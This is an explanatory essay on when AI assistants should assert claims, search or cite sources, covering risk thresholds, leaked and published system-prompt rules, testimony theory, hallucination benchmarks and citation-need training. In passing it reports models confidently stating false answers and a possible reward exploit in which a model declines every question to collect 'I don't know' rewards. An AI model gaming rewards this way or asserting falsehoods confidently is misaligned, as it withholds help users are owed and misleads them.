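A model can be confidently wrong even on a question it is able to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes to a prompt could cause such errors. Checking with a different model may not catch them, because both models can make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

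Facts that change are an even clearer case. Suppose the head of an agency resigned three months after a model's training ended, and the training text named that person as its head thousands of times. The name gets a high token probability, every sample agrees, and the model states high confidence. All three methods measure how firmly the training text supports the claim, so none of them would reveal the resignation, even with better calibration on old facts.

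A base rate would. If heads of agencies serve four years on average and are equally likely to leave in any month, the chance that one has left within t months of the end of training is

1 − e^(−t/48)

That is about 12% after six months. The assistant should start searching for the name after about five months if the threshold is 10%, or after one month if it is 2%. The tenure is again made up, but the only information the calculation needs from the model is the date its training ended. A designer can do the calculation once for a whole class of claims and record the result as a rule.

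### Rules on when to search

Anthropic has included such a rule in Claude's system prompt, the text it places before every conversation to guide the model. Anthropic publishes the main part of this prompt but leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, examined a leaked copy that contained the search instructions. In them, Anthropic told Claude to answer from its own knowledge when information was stable and to "search immediately" when a topic was time-sensitive. If it was unclear whether a search was needed, Claude was to answer directly and offer to search. Anthropic also listed requests that never needed a search, including coding help, explanations of concepts, and questions about events from long ago, such as the signing of the US Constitution.

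These instructions tell the model to search for facts that change, such as who heads an agency, even when it is certain of the answer. The leaked copy also told Claude to leave out a source it wasn't confident about, which at least avoids adding a citation that can't help catch an error.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) says the model's reliable knowledge ends in June 2026. If someone asks about a current officeholder, Claude is to give the latest name it has, warn that it may be out of date and point the user to web search. It must also tell the user when it can't verify a specific figure, name or web address, and say it doesn't know when it has no real basis for one. These rules require Claude to disclose the risk of error, but not to search.

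Claude appears to get its search rules separately from the system prompt that Anthropic publishes. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) writes that Fable 5.1 reported having unpublished guidelines on web search and citation. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but leaked copies of the instructions do contain a section on search. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares two leaked copies and finds that Anthropic replaced set numbers of tool calls, such as one for a single fact, with an instruction to use as many as a good answer needs and no more. Anthropic may have made the change because Claude had followed the numbers too literally.

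A warning without a search leaves the checking to the reader. In the formula, "this may be out of date" has a very low c, but its d is only the chance that the reader checks. Anthropic has at times told Claude to do the checking itself. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) highlights a new passage with instructions to use a tool such as search to fill in missing information before asking the user, and to prefer this to having the user look it up.

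In Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the April 2026 version for Opus 4.7 has Claude say so whenever it is not "absolutely certain" that what it recalls is true and relevant. Taken literally, this sets the threshold for doubt at zero, so almost every claim would carry a warning. The version for Fable 5.1 drops the word "absolutely".

### Rules on stating uncertainty

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, is closer to the formula. It advises expressing uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does. The October 2025 version mentions the degree of uncertainty and the impact of a wrong answer, which correspond to p and L. A model that isn't confident enough should use a tool to find out more, qualify its answer or explain that it can't answer confidently. If the doubtful detail isn't essential, the model should leave it out.

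The document also ranks outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong answer. Deciding when to hedge requires scores as well as a ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −4 points. Hedging then beats a confident answer once the risk of error passes about 6%, and giving no answer beats hedging above 44%. If errors are five times as bad, at −5 and −20, the cutoffs drop to about 1% and 14%. A model that is equally unsure about a dose and a trivia question should therefore hedge on the dose and answer the trivia question flatly.

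Two examples in the document show how the model should judge its own risk of error. It may answer from memory when asked for the MD5 hash of "hello" (a 32-character string that a standard formula produces from the word), because programming tutorials all over the web print that hash. When asked for the hash of "gremlin", it should recommend a proper tool. These examples apply Mallen and colleagues' finding about popular and rare subjects.

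The other example is about Paraguay's population. The approved answer uses a web search and gives an estimate with its date. The rejected one recalls an exact figure for the current population and attributes it to the 2022 national census. That citation would make the answer look well supported to most readers, but the source is recalled from memory and probably out of date. Here OpenAI arrives at the same rule as the leaked Claude instructions, that an assistant should search for facts that change.

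OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report a later update to the document, in August 2026, that clarifies how to handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. OpenAI also describes the document as partly a target for its models, which don't yet follow it perfectly.

### The five claims under both kinds of rule

The table applies the formula with c = 1 and d = 0.5. All the risks and losses are illustrative. The last column combines the instructions from both companies.

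| Claim | Error risk | Loss | Threshold | By the formula | By the companies' instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water freezes at 0 °C at normal pressure | 0.1% | 5 | 40% | Assert | Assert from memory |
| 1 January 2000 was a Saturday | 2% | 5 | 40% | Assert | Assert from memory |
| The maximum daily dose of a painkiller | 3% | 100 | 2% | Back | Search or hedge if unsure |
| The current head of a government agency | 12% after six months | 20 | 10% | Back | Search, however sure the model is |
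| Rent control reduces the supply of rental housing | 30% | 20 | 10% | Back | Describe the competing positions |

The assistant would need to be more careful about the weekday if someone were using it to work out a legal deadline. If an error would cause a loss of 100, a 2% risk is exactly at the threshold, and a quick calendar calculation would be worth the effort.

When the question is who heads the agency, the instruction to search is better than the formula unless a designer supplies the base rate. A model that estimates its own risk of error might put it at 1% and name last year's head.

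For the painkiller, the formula gives the right result only if the 3% estimate is accurate. The rule to search for changing facts doesn't help, because maximum doses rarely change. OpenAI's attention to stakes helps only if the model already has some doubt. Designers could address this by extending the search rule to stable facts where an error could injure someone, such as doses and drug interactions. This would in effect set a minimum value for p, however confident the model is.

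The formula fits rent control poorly because people disagree about what would make a claim about it wrong. The effects may differ between cities and over time, and citing a single supporting study leaves d low, since a reader who opens the study will find that it agrees with the claim. Anthropic's published instructions treat such disputes separately from factual doubt. On contested political topics, Claude may withhold its own opinion and give a fair overview of existing positions.

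## Whether an AI's word deserves default trust

Non-reductionists about testimony hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt, a view they developed for human speakers. If it extends to language models, an assistant may assert most claims without evidence and wait for the user to object. The rule that every checkable claim needs a source depends on the view not extending to them, and the error-risk formula replaces default trust with an estimated probability.

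### Whether a language model asserts anything

One reason to withhold default trust is that a model's outputs may not be assertions. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing something and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They include sanctions because they regard assertion as a social practice with norms. If a colleague keeps naming the wrong agency head, for example, people sanction them by complaining and eventually no longer asking.

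A model trained only to predict text doesn't meet the requirement that its outputs have a descriptive function. It completes "The maximum daily dose is" with likely words, whether the text is a medical leaflet or a crime novel. Butlin and Viebahn accept that further training for correctness, or for sticking to sources, may give the outputs this function. They still deny that such a model makes assertions, because its users can't sanction it.

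Developers penalize false answers in training, and those penalties change later answers. But a user who took the wrong dose on a model's advice has no part in the penalties, and the model has no reputation to lose. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum essay, similarly argues that anyone who publicly asserts a claim should stake some reputation on it.

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, finds that philosophers of testimony usually assume a testifier must intend to tell someone something, bear responsibility for its truth and be the kind of thing one can trust. For this reason, Elizabeth Fricker classes automated train announcements as fake testimony.

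If models don't assert, some of the better arguments for default trust don't cover them. Simion's argument that speakers follow the norms of assertion to protect their reputation doesn't apply to a speaker without a reputation. The problem is probably worse for Burge's argument, which treats an intelligible statement as a sign of a rational source. A language model can produce intelligible statements on any subject, true or false, so fluency is now much weaker evidence of such a source.

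Perhaps whoever runs the assistant is the real speaker. Butlin and Viebahn note that people can use AI systems to generate assertions on their own behalf. If a pharmacy's website assistant states a dose, it seems fair to treat the pharmacy as having stated it, and courts can sanction a pharmacy. This reasoning works less well for general-purpose assistants. OpenAI's warnings about inaccuracy helped it defeat the defamation claim in Georgia, and a company that tells users not to rely on an answer has hardly vouched for it. A company that wants users to believe its assistant's assertions by default, without evidence, should accept some responsibility when they are false.

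### Accounts that let machines testify

Other philosophers would change the definition of testimony. According to Freiman, Christopher Green thinks that some beliefs people get from machines are ordinary testimonial beliefs. A traveler who hears that the train leaves at noon understands the words the same way and forms the same belief whether they come from a clerk or a loudspeaker. Freiman objects that this would credit machines with intentions and responsibility they don't have, and proposes a separate category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs based on claims in ordinary language from a non-human source.

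Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends AI testimony and considers Freiman's middle category, also called "quasi-testimony", unnecessary. *Socially Distributed Cognition and the Epistemology of Testimony* considers a more radical option for human testimony, which is to drop the requirement that each speaker be competent and honest and look instead to a whole system of people. By extension, a model, a search engine and a program that checks citations might together deserve trust that the model alone doesn't.

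In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) observes that users tell a chatbot that it is wrong, accept its retractions and cite its answers. In Craig's terms, they treat it as an informant, whom people question and hold to standards, and not as a mere source of information, such as a thermometer. Petruzella's main concern is that people then dismiss what AI systems say about their own inner states. The observation about informants is convincing for ordinary factual questions, but it shows only how people treat a chatbot's answers, and they might trust those answers more than they should.

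If Green is right that models testify, non-reductionists would let users believe a model's bare assertions by default. But evidence that a particular model often gives false answers on a subject is a reason for doubt, so a defender of machine testimony also has to look at the model's test results.

### Reading a model like an instrument

People rightly rely on clocks, though clocks don't assert anything. Goldberg, in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, argues that relying on a person is different. On his view, which Gerken calls the extendedness hypothesis in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, judging how reliably a hearer formed a belief includes judging how the speaker arrived at the claim. If a friend misread the calendar and told you that 1 January 2000 was a Sunday, her mistake would count against your belief, even if it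 was sensible to ask her. Goldberg denies that the same applies to mere mechanisms such as clocks.

Goldberg's argument concerns clocks, but if language models are instruments like clocks, users need grounds for thinking them reliable. According to Freiman, Ernest Sosa holds that people may trust their senses by default but need a rational basis for trusting an instrument, which they gain by using it repeatedly and finding that it is right. People who keep missing trains will learn that their clock is slow, but they may never find out whether an assistant's answer about the effects of rent control was true. Long use of an assistant can therefore make people confident in it without giving them much evidence that it is reliable.

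In Alan Millar's example of a fuel gauge, the amount of fuel in the tank causes the reading, so the reading changes as the fuel runs down. A model answering from memory has no such connection to the current head of an agency. If she resigns, the model still gives her name. Retrieval restores part of the connection, provided that someone has updated the page it retrieves.

Freiman objects that the instrument view assesses the device and the user's eyesight but neglects the content of the device's output. This is a fair criticism of accounts built around gauges, but testing the content topic by topic can meet it. A thermometer measures one quantity and needs one calibration, whereas an assistant that answers questions about tax, drug doses and medieval history needs a separate check on each. On this view, a bare assertion is acceptable only on topics where the assistant has passed such a check.

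Some accounts describe what AI systems say as testimony without meaning it literally. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) treats talk with chatbots as a kind of make-believe and connects it to the study of scientific instruments. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, proposes modeling an AI system as a human testifier without claiming that it is one. The thesis draws on Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science, whose standard example is treating gas molecules as tiny billiard balls. On this model, deciding which AI system to rely on is much like deciding which of several experts to trust.

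The thesis criticizes Freiman and others for revising concepts in ways that do little to settle questions such as whether an AI's word deserves default trust. The label "technology-based belief" doesn't help a user decide whether to believe the dose on the screen. Modeling the AI on a human expert gives more guidance. A patient would want to know an expert's record on the subject and whether the expert admits ignorance, and can ask the same about a model. But a model has no counterpart to the expert's fear of disgrace, so its record has to count for more.

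Reliability may not be enough to justify trusting an AI's word by default. In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) imagines a citizen who asks a reliable chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. Jülich argues that in high-stakes domains a flat yes or no needs a certificate, meaning grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought that asserting a mathematical statement requires a construction that proves it.

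This argument is persuasive for accusations. Even if a model is right 99% of the time, its accusation gives the citizen no evidence about this secretary and gives the secretary nothing specific to rebut. Jülich doesn't demand evidence for the freezing point of water, where the demand would be absurd. A painkiller dose does need evidence, but a link to the leaflet is probably enough.

### What the guessing rates measure

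Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests how often models answer when they should have admitted ignorance. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 questions, which models must answer from memory because they get no tools.

Results varied widely between models in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

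The firm calls this the hallucination rate, and it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the definition:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator excludes every question the model answered correctly. Out of 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58 right. It gives wrong answers to 11% of the other 42, or about five, so its error rate over the whole test is about 5%.

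Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If S is the net score and r the guessing rate, both written as fractions, the share of correct answers is

a = (S + r) / (1 + r)

Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a guessing rate of 50%, so this gives 0.98 / 1.5, or about 65%. The other missing figures in the table come from the same calculation. The last column excludes partial answers.

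| Model | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher guessing rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer occasions to guess. GPT-6.2 Astra had the most correct answers after Fable 5.2, so it presumably got between 65% and 79% right. At its guessing rate of 59%, it would have answered between 12% and 21% of all the questions wrong.

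The last column matters most to a user deciding whether to believe a claim given without evidence. It estimates the chance that an answer is false when the model chooses to answer. Argon does best on this measure, but it fails to give a correct answer to about half the questions. A model could get a guessing rate of zero by refusing to answer anything.

These figures overstate the everyday risk. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy when it updated the test, so the 13% error rate doesn't measure how often a model gets simple facts wrong, such as the freezing point of water. Calling the wrong answers "guesses" also goes beyond what the test shows, because a model that is certain of a false answer gets the same mark as one that picks a date at random. Users can do much less about false certainty than about guessing.

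### Trust in AI, in a model, or in a model on a topic

These results vary too widely for "AI" as a whole to deserve default trust. Trusting people in general has some basis in their shared upbringing and norms, and in the trouble they get into for lying. But two AI assistants may look identical on the screen even though one gives false answers five times as often as the other.

Trusting a company's models is hardly safer, because the record can change with each release. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had cut the guessing rate from 92% to 51% on an earlier version of the test. On the updated version, its rate was 50%, but that of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was 59%. Google's newer Carbon showed more knowledge than Argon but also guessed more.

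Users may not have time to learn from experience how much to trust a model. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) describes a model that was replaced after a week. The guessing rate fell from 60% to 54% with the replacement. The rate can also change with the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. Gemini 4 Carbon had a guessing rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

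How much trust an AI's word deserves also depends on the subject. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) covered 42 topics in six domains at launch, and no model led in all six. Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. All three models are now old, but the advice to choose a model by its intended use still makes sense, because a good record on legal questions is weak evidence that a model will be right about drug doses.

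So trust should be specific to the model version, the setting and the topic, much as in Fricker's local reductionism. It should also depend on the kind of question within a topic. Nearly any current model deserves default trust on the freezing point of water, but none deserves it on who heads an agency this month unless it has searched.

Ordinary users can't keep such records, and many won't know which version they are using. The company knows the version and can test it before deciding where it may assert claims without evidence. Even Argon's 4% on hard questions would exceed the illustrative 2% threshold for a painkiller dose. A question about a common painkiller's dose is easier than most in the test, so the real risk may be far lower, but a company would have to test the AI on several hundred dose questions to show that.

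A model that knows little can still be useful if it recognizes what it doesn't know. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) suggest that models with modest knowledge and low guessing rates may suit systems with tools, because these models can hand the questions that need a search to those tools. A model that knows more but seldom admits ignorance would need fixed rules on when to search.

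### What Google DeepMind's researchers ask for

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research set out what AI systems should do to deserve trust as sources of knowledge. They leave open whether these systems have justified beliefs or intentions, and judge the systems by what they reliably do and how this affects people. Their position is closer to the instrument view than to Butlin and Viebahn's.

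They first want systems to show competence in each domain before wide deployment, through expert-supervised tests with agreed thresholds. The tests should continue as facts change. For instance, a system that learns that Leo XIV is the new pope should also update what it says about the Catholic Church's views. A system should separate established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and be able to explain why a dispute exists. On rent control, it should say whether economists disagree because they lack data or because they interpret the same data differently.

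Marchal and colleagues also ask for behavior that would count as virtuous in a person, such as avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and revising claims when new evidence appears. The guessing rate roughly measures whether a model admits its limits, but a model can score well on it and still refuse to correct a mistake.

Some of their proposals concern the systems around a model. Verifiable credentials could show which version is running, so that a user or another program could look up that version's test results. Public logs could record major updates and retractions of false outputs. Under their proposals, the public would also help decide how much error is acceptable in fields such as medicine and law. These measures would not let a misled user sanction the model, but they would make its developer easier to hold to account. The proposals also include "knowledge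 sanctuaries", protected collections of human-checked material that would serve as a reference.

The most relevant demand for claims asserted without evidence is falsifiability. On request, a system should give an audit trail of its evidence, the tools it used, how it vetted its sources and what would make its conclusion wrong. An assistant could then assert a claim first and give its reasons when challenged, as in Brandom's model of conversation. For example, it could state the weekday of 1 January 2000 without explanation and show its calculation if asked.

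The trail is useful only if it describes how the model reached the answer, which a citation found afterwards does not do. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may also be a rationalization. They hope that research into the internal workings of models will let auditors check whether it is, but warn that the methods may not scale to the largest models. Meanwhile, a system can record which pages it opened and when. That record is enough to check a claim about who heads an agency, but it reveals little about an answer from memory.

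## Whether models can learn which claims need evidence

Rules such as "search for the name of any current officeholder" settle some cases, but nobody can write a rule for every claim an assistant might make. Developers can instead train a model on claims labeled as needing evidence or not. What the model learns depends on where the labels come from. Researchers have taken them from Wikipedia's editors, from readers who compared pairs of sentences, and from tests of whether a model could answer a question without searching.

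### Labels from Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia's editors have decided millions of times whether a sentence needs a source. In *Citation Needed*, Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019) used these decisions to test a small neural network. They took 20,000 sentences from featured articles, which editors rate highest, and removed the citation markers. Half originally had a citation, and half came from paragraphs with no citations. The network had to tell the two groups apart.

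The network scored 0.90 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed sentences and false alarms. Individual editors scored 0.77 on the same task, mainly because they asked for citations where the finished articles had none. The network may have done better because it learned from the combined decisions of many editors, who often discuss citations at length before an article earns featured status.

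But the network partly learned page layout. Its strongest cue by far was whether a sentence was in the article's opening section, where editors usually leave out a citation if the article gives it further down. An AI assistant can't use that cue. The network also failed on transcripts of political debates, where it tended to label every sentence as needing no citation, even sentences fact-checkers had marked for checking.

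Redi and colleagues also listed eight reasons to cite a sentence, such as a quotation or a statistic, and five reasons not to, such as common knowledge. A second network, which had few examples to learn from, predicted the reason for a citation. It scored about 0.6 for historical and scientific claims but only 0.04 for controversial ones, even though controversy is the reason closest to the courts' test of reasonable dispute.

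The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, now uses a newer classifier. Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*, trained it on 100,000 sentences in five languages and tested it on 30,000 in ten. The classifier labeled 68% of the test sentences correctly. The network from 2019 scored 59% on the English sentences, and four general-purpose language models, given instructions but no special training, scored 52% to 57%. Those four were fairly small or old because the foundation needs a model it can run cheaply.

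*Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of five million sentences in 18 languages. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters separately on each language to detect which sentences need citations. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The trained model reached 90% in English, but in the other languages it ranged from 54% in Bulgarian to 80% in Vietnamese. Given only instructions, a GPT-5 model and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached at most 82% in English and did worse on average across the languages.

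The gap between 90% and 68% probably has less to do with the models than with one common kind of sentence, which has no citation of its own but shares a paragraph with a sentence that does. Redi and colleagues left such sentences out. Baigutanova and colleagues labeled them as not needing a citation. Quaremba and colleagues labeled them as needing one, because the nearby citation often covers them too. As a result, 57% of the English sentences in the foundation's data need a citation, compared with 98% in the 18-language collection. (The larger collection also omits opening sections, which explains some of the difference.)

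Editors' citation habits also vary between languages. The German article on Augsburg has six paragraphs about the city's rivers and other waters, and a single citation at the end appears to cover them all. Under the labeling rule, the first five paragraphs count as needing no evidence. When Quaremba and colleagues translated their English test into other languages, models trained only on English still got up to 87% right. On sentences taken from those languages' Wikipedias, accuracy fell by 15 to 20 points. The drop evidently came from the different topics and citation habits rather than the languages themselves.

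Low scores for the general-purpose models are also easy to misread. On Dutch sentences, the GPT-5 model had an accuracy of 51% and an F1 of 0.66, close to the 50% and 0.67 that a program would get by answering "citation needed" every time. So the model was applying a much stricter standard than the editors', as the individual editors in 2019 had done to a lesser degree. For an assistant that answers medical questions, being too strict may be better than being too lenient.

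A further test used ordinary articles, where many citations are missing, so Quaremba and colleagues corrected the labels by hand. Their trained model scored 87% in English, only slightly better than the 86% it would have scored by flagging every sentence, since 85 of the 99 sentences needed a citation.

An assistant that perfectly imitated Wikipedia's editors would still sometimes leave out evidence its readers need. Editors don't cite a source for the plot of *Avatar*, because the film is the obvious source. But an assistant that retells the plot from memory can get it wrong, and the reader may not have seen the film.

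### Labels from readers

Ando and Harada took 6,000 Wikipedia sentences that editors had tagged as having a problem, arranged them in pairs and asked 402 people which sentence in each pair should get the citation. After they removed pairs with broken text, 2,596 pairs were left. They sorted 19 of the editors' tags into eight categories: missing information, errors copied from a source, doubtful claims, vague wording, bias, medical content, jargon and unclear text.

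Annotators chose medical sentences over every other category, including vague sentences (76% to 24%) and jargon (57% to 43%). Most other comparisons were close. Someone who always picked the category that people favored overall would have matched the annotators about 57% of the time.

Ando and Harada then gave the pairs to 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table shows seven of them. The last three columns show how often people and models chose each type of sentence when it was in the pair.

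| | Agreement with people | Tagged "citation needed" | Contains a number | Names a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 58.7% | 61.9% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 62.7% | 73.5% | 57.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen Max | 62.4% | 68.6% | 59.6% | 47.4% |
| Llama 70B | 61.6% | 74.8% | 57.7% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.5% | 70.1% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5 | 61.2% | 68.6% | 61.6% | 48.5% |
| Mistral Small | 57.3% | 64.5% | 48.0% | 43.9% |
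| Llama 1B | 50.0% | 52.9% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

The best model agreed with people 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All the models chose sentences with numbers less often than people did, though GPT-5 and Claude came within a percentage point. Missing these sentences matters for claims such as the dose of a painkiller, which a reader can't use unless the number is right. The result for personal names is weaker evidence of what readers want, because people chose sentences with names only 52% of the time.

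All the models except the smallest favored sentences that editors had tagged "citation needed". Ando and Harada attribute this to the training text, which includes a lot of Wikipedia along with its tags. But editors added those tags because a source was missing, so the models' preference matched the editors' judgment rather than the annotators'. Whether this is a fault depends on whose judgment an assistant should follow.

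The researchers also tried to teach five models this preference with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the option people chose and less likely to produce the one they rejected. Agreement rose by 11.8% for Llama 1B, from about 50% to 56%, and by 9% to 10% for Llama 3B and Mistral Large. It fell by 1.6% for Llama 70B and by 0.2% for Mistral Small, but with about 1,300 test pairs, chance could explain both declines. These results show that training on people's choices can help a weak model, but they don't show whether it helps a strong one.

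A figure of 63% is hard to interpret because only one person judged each pair. If people split 63 to 37 on a typical pair, a model that always picked the majority's choice would match a single annotator only 63% of the time. The best models could then already be as accurate as the data allow. Having a second person judge even a few hundred pairs would have given a rough estimate of the highest accuracy a model could reach.

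The choice of sentences is a bigger problem for anyone building an assistant. Every sentence had a fault tag, so the data contain few claims as well known as the freezing point of water, and a model can't learn from them which claims need no citation. The annotators had to choose one sentence from each pair, even if both needed a source or neither did. All the medical sentences had a tag that asked for a medical citation, so the annotators may have favored them partly because they were badly sourced.

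The labels also record whether annotators wanted a source for a claim, which doesn't show whether the claim was wrong. An annotator may well want a source for a sentence about a drug dose, but the label would be the same whether the dose was right or ten times too high.

### The decision to look something up

Whether an assistant can cite a source often depends on its decision to search. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) examines how searching affects the answers of nine models. The researchers assembled 1,188 questions, half of which have no proper answer. Some are about the future, such as who will win the 2030 World Cup. Others contain a false assumption, such as that tigers lay eggs, or leave out essential information, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the US state. A good response to these questions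 is to decline, correct the mistake or ask what the user means, and the researchers count all three as abstention.

With a search tool, the models answered 68.8% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5% without one. But they abstained on 47.7% of the unanswerable questions, down from 54.7%. They did worst on questions with missing context, where abstention fell from 28% to 22%.

This is probably because people write down what they know far more often than what nobody knows. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question had no answer. The models abstained at least 89% of the time when all the relevant evidence indicated that a question had no answer, but less than 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support an answer.

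This affects ordinary questions about medicine. "How much of this can I take?" has no single answer if the limit depends on the user's age. A search will still find a number, but the assistant should first ask who is taking the medicine.

Xie and colleagues also measured what correct responses cost:

cost per correct response = total cost of all responses / number of correct responses

The cost of one response is

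tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

A response that uses 100 tokens of writing, 1,000 tokens of reading and one search therefore costs 100 + 250 + 500 = 850. Search doubled the average cost per correct response, from 382 to 765. For OpenAI's o4-mini, cost nearly tripled between the lowest and highest reasoning effort settings, while overall accuracy slipped from 60.4% to 60.0%.

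The measure is useful for finding wasted searches, but it scores a correct claim the same with or without a source. Any search for a fact that the model would have stated correctly anyway therefore looks like waste, though it may be useful to a reader who wants to check a dose. The measure also doesn't account for stakes, since a correct quiz answer counts as much as a correct dose.

Instructions alone improved the models' decisions. When Xie and colleagues told six of the models to consider abstaining, correct abstention rose from 50% to 60% and the cost per correct response fell by about a quarter, while correct answers fell slightly, from 71.4% to 69.9%. The models are no longer new, and the researchers took their unanswerable questions from existing tests, so the size of the problem in current products may be quite different.

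### Training the decision to search

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists reinforcement learning as one way to teach a model when to search. The model makes many attempts, and the training rewards the good ones. The difficulty is choosing the reward.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, showed how two obvious rewards fail. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. Searching often helped and carried no penalty, so within 50 training steps the model was searching on nearly every question. Later in training, about half its searches came after it had already found enough evidence. They then tried a fixed penalty for searching. The model stopped making searches it needed, and around step 250 its training collapsed.

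Their solution is to find out, during training, which questions the model needs to search for. It attempts each question several times with search switched off and several times with search switched on. The comparison determines the label:

- If enough of the attempts without search are correct, the question needs no search, and every search costs points.
- If every attempt without search fails but some with search succeed, the question needs a search. Only searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer cost points.
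- In all other cases the need is unclear, and searching costs nothing.

The penalty applies only when the answer is fully correct, and only after a first phase in which the model learns to search freely. This delay keeps the model from giving up on search before it can search well.

On seven sets of factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 48.7% correctly with 0.97 searches per question. The most accurate rival method got 49.8% but needed 2.19 searches. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the new method was more accurate than that rival and used fewer searches. So a model can learn when to search, at least for short factual questions and in small models.

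The labels have to change as the model does. In an early experiment by Tang and colleagues, the share of questions that the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Whether a search is needed therefore depends on the current state of the model as well as on the question. Wikipedia's labels can't reflect this, because an editor's citations are the same for every model that learns from them.

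Two other methods address problems that this one doesn't solve. To preserve abstention, *BAPO* (2026) rewards "I don't know" when none of the model's attempts at a question is correct. A model could exploit this by declining every question, so the method sometimes turns the reward off, depending partly on how often the model declines.

A correct answer after a search doesn't prove that the search helped, because the model may have ignored the results and answered from memory. *Search-G1* (2026) uses the model itself to estimate, from the prompt, whether it could answer without searching and, from the answer, how much it relied on what it found. Rewarding real reliance on the evidence should make citations more faithful and searches less frequent.

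### Which labels would teach which test

The courts' test is whether anyone could reasonably dispute a claim. The best labels for training a model to apply it would record actual disputes, and Wikipedia has many. Editors there add a "citation needed" tag when they want a source, and in September 2025 more than 550,000 English articles contained at least one. When Redi and colleagues trained a version of their network on tagged sentences, the position of a sentence no longer helped, and the most useful words included "believe", "disagree" and "claim", though each was only a weak clue.

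Ordinary citations also partly reflect disputes. Redi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that editors add citations mainly to protect text they expect others to remove. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore learn a rough version of the courts' test, mixed with habits of layout. The labels in these data sets don't record whether an unquestionable source, such as a calendar, could settle the claim, which is the other route to judicial notice.

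Teaching a model the risk test requires labels that depend on whether the model is right, as they do in Tang and colleagues' comparison. If a model attempts a question ten times without searching and gets it right seven times, its error risk is about 30%. Comparing the ten answers with the correct one catches an error that the model makes every time, which checking whether the answers agree with one another would miss.

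These labels still don't account for how much harm an error would do. Tang and colleagues give the highest reward to a correct answer without a search, so a model that usually remembers the painkiller dose would learn to state it without a source. Developers would also have to require far more than ten correct attempts before labeling a medical question as safe to answer from memory.

Readers' choices could help decide which subjects deserve this stricter treatment. Ando and Harada's annotators probably favored medical sentences because medical errors can hurt people, and that harm is the loss in the risk formula. Developers could use the model's mistakes to estimate the risk and readers' requests to estimate the loss. But the annotators would have to see the conversation, since the stakes depend on what the user will do with the answer.

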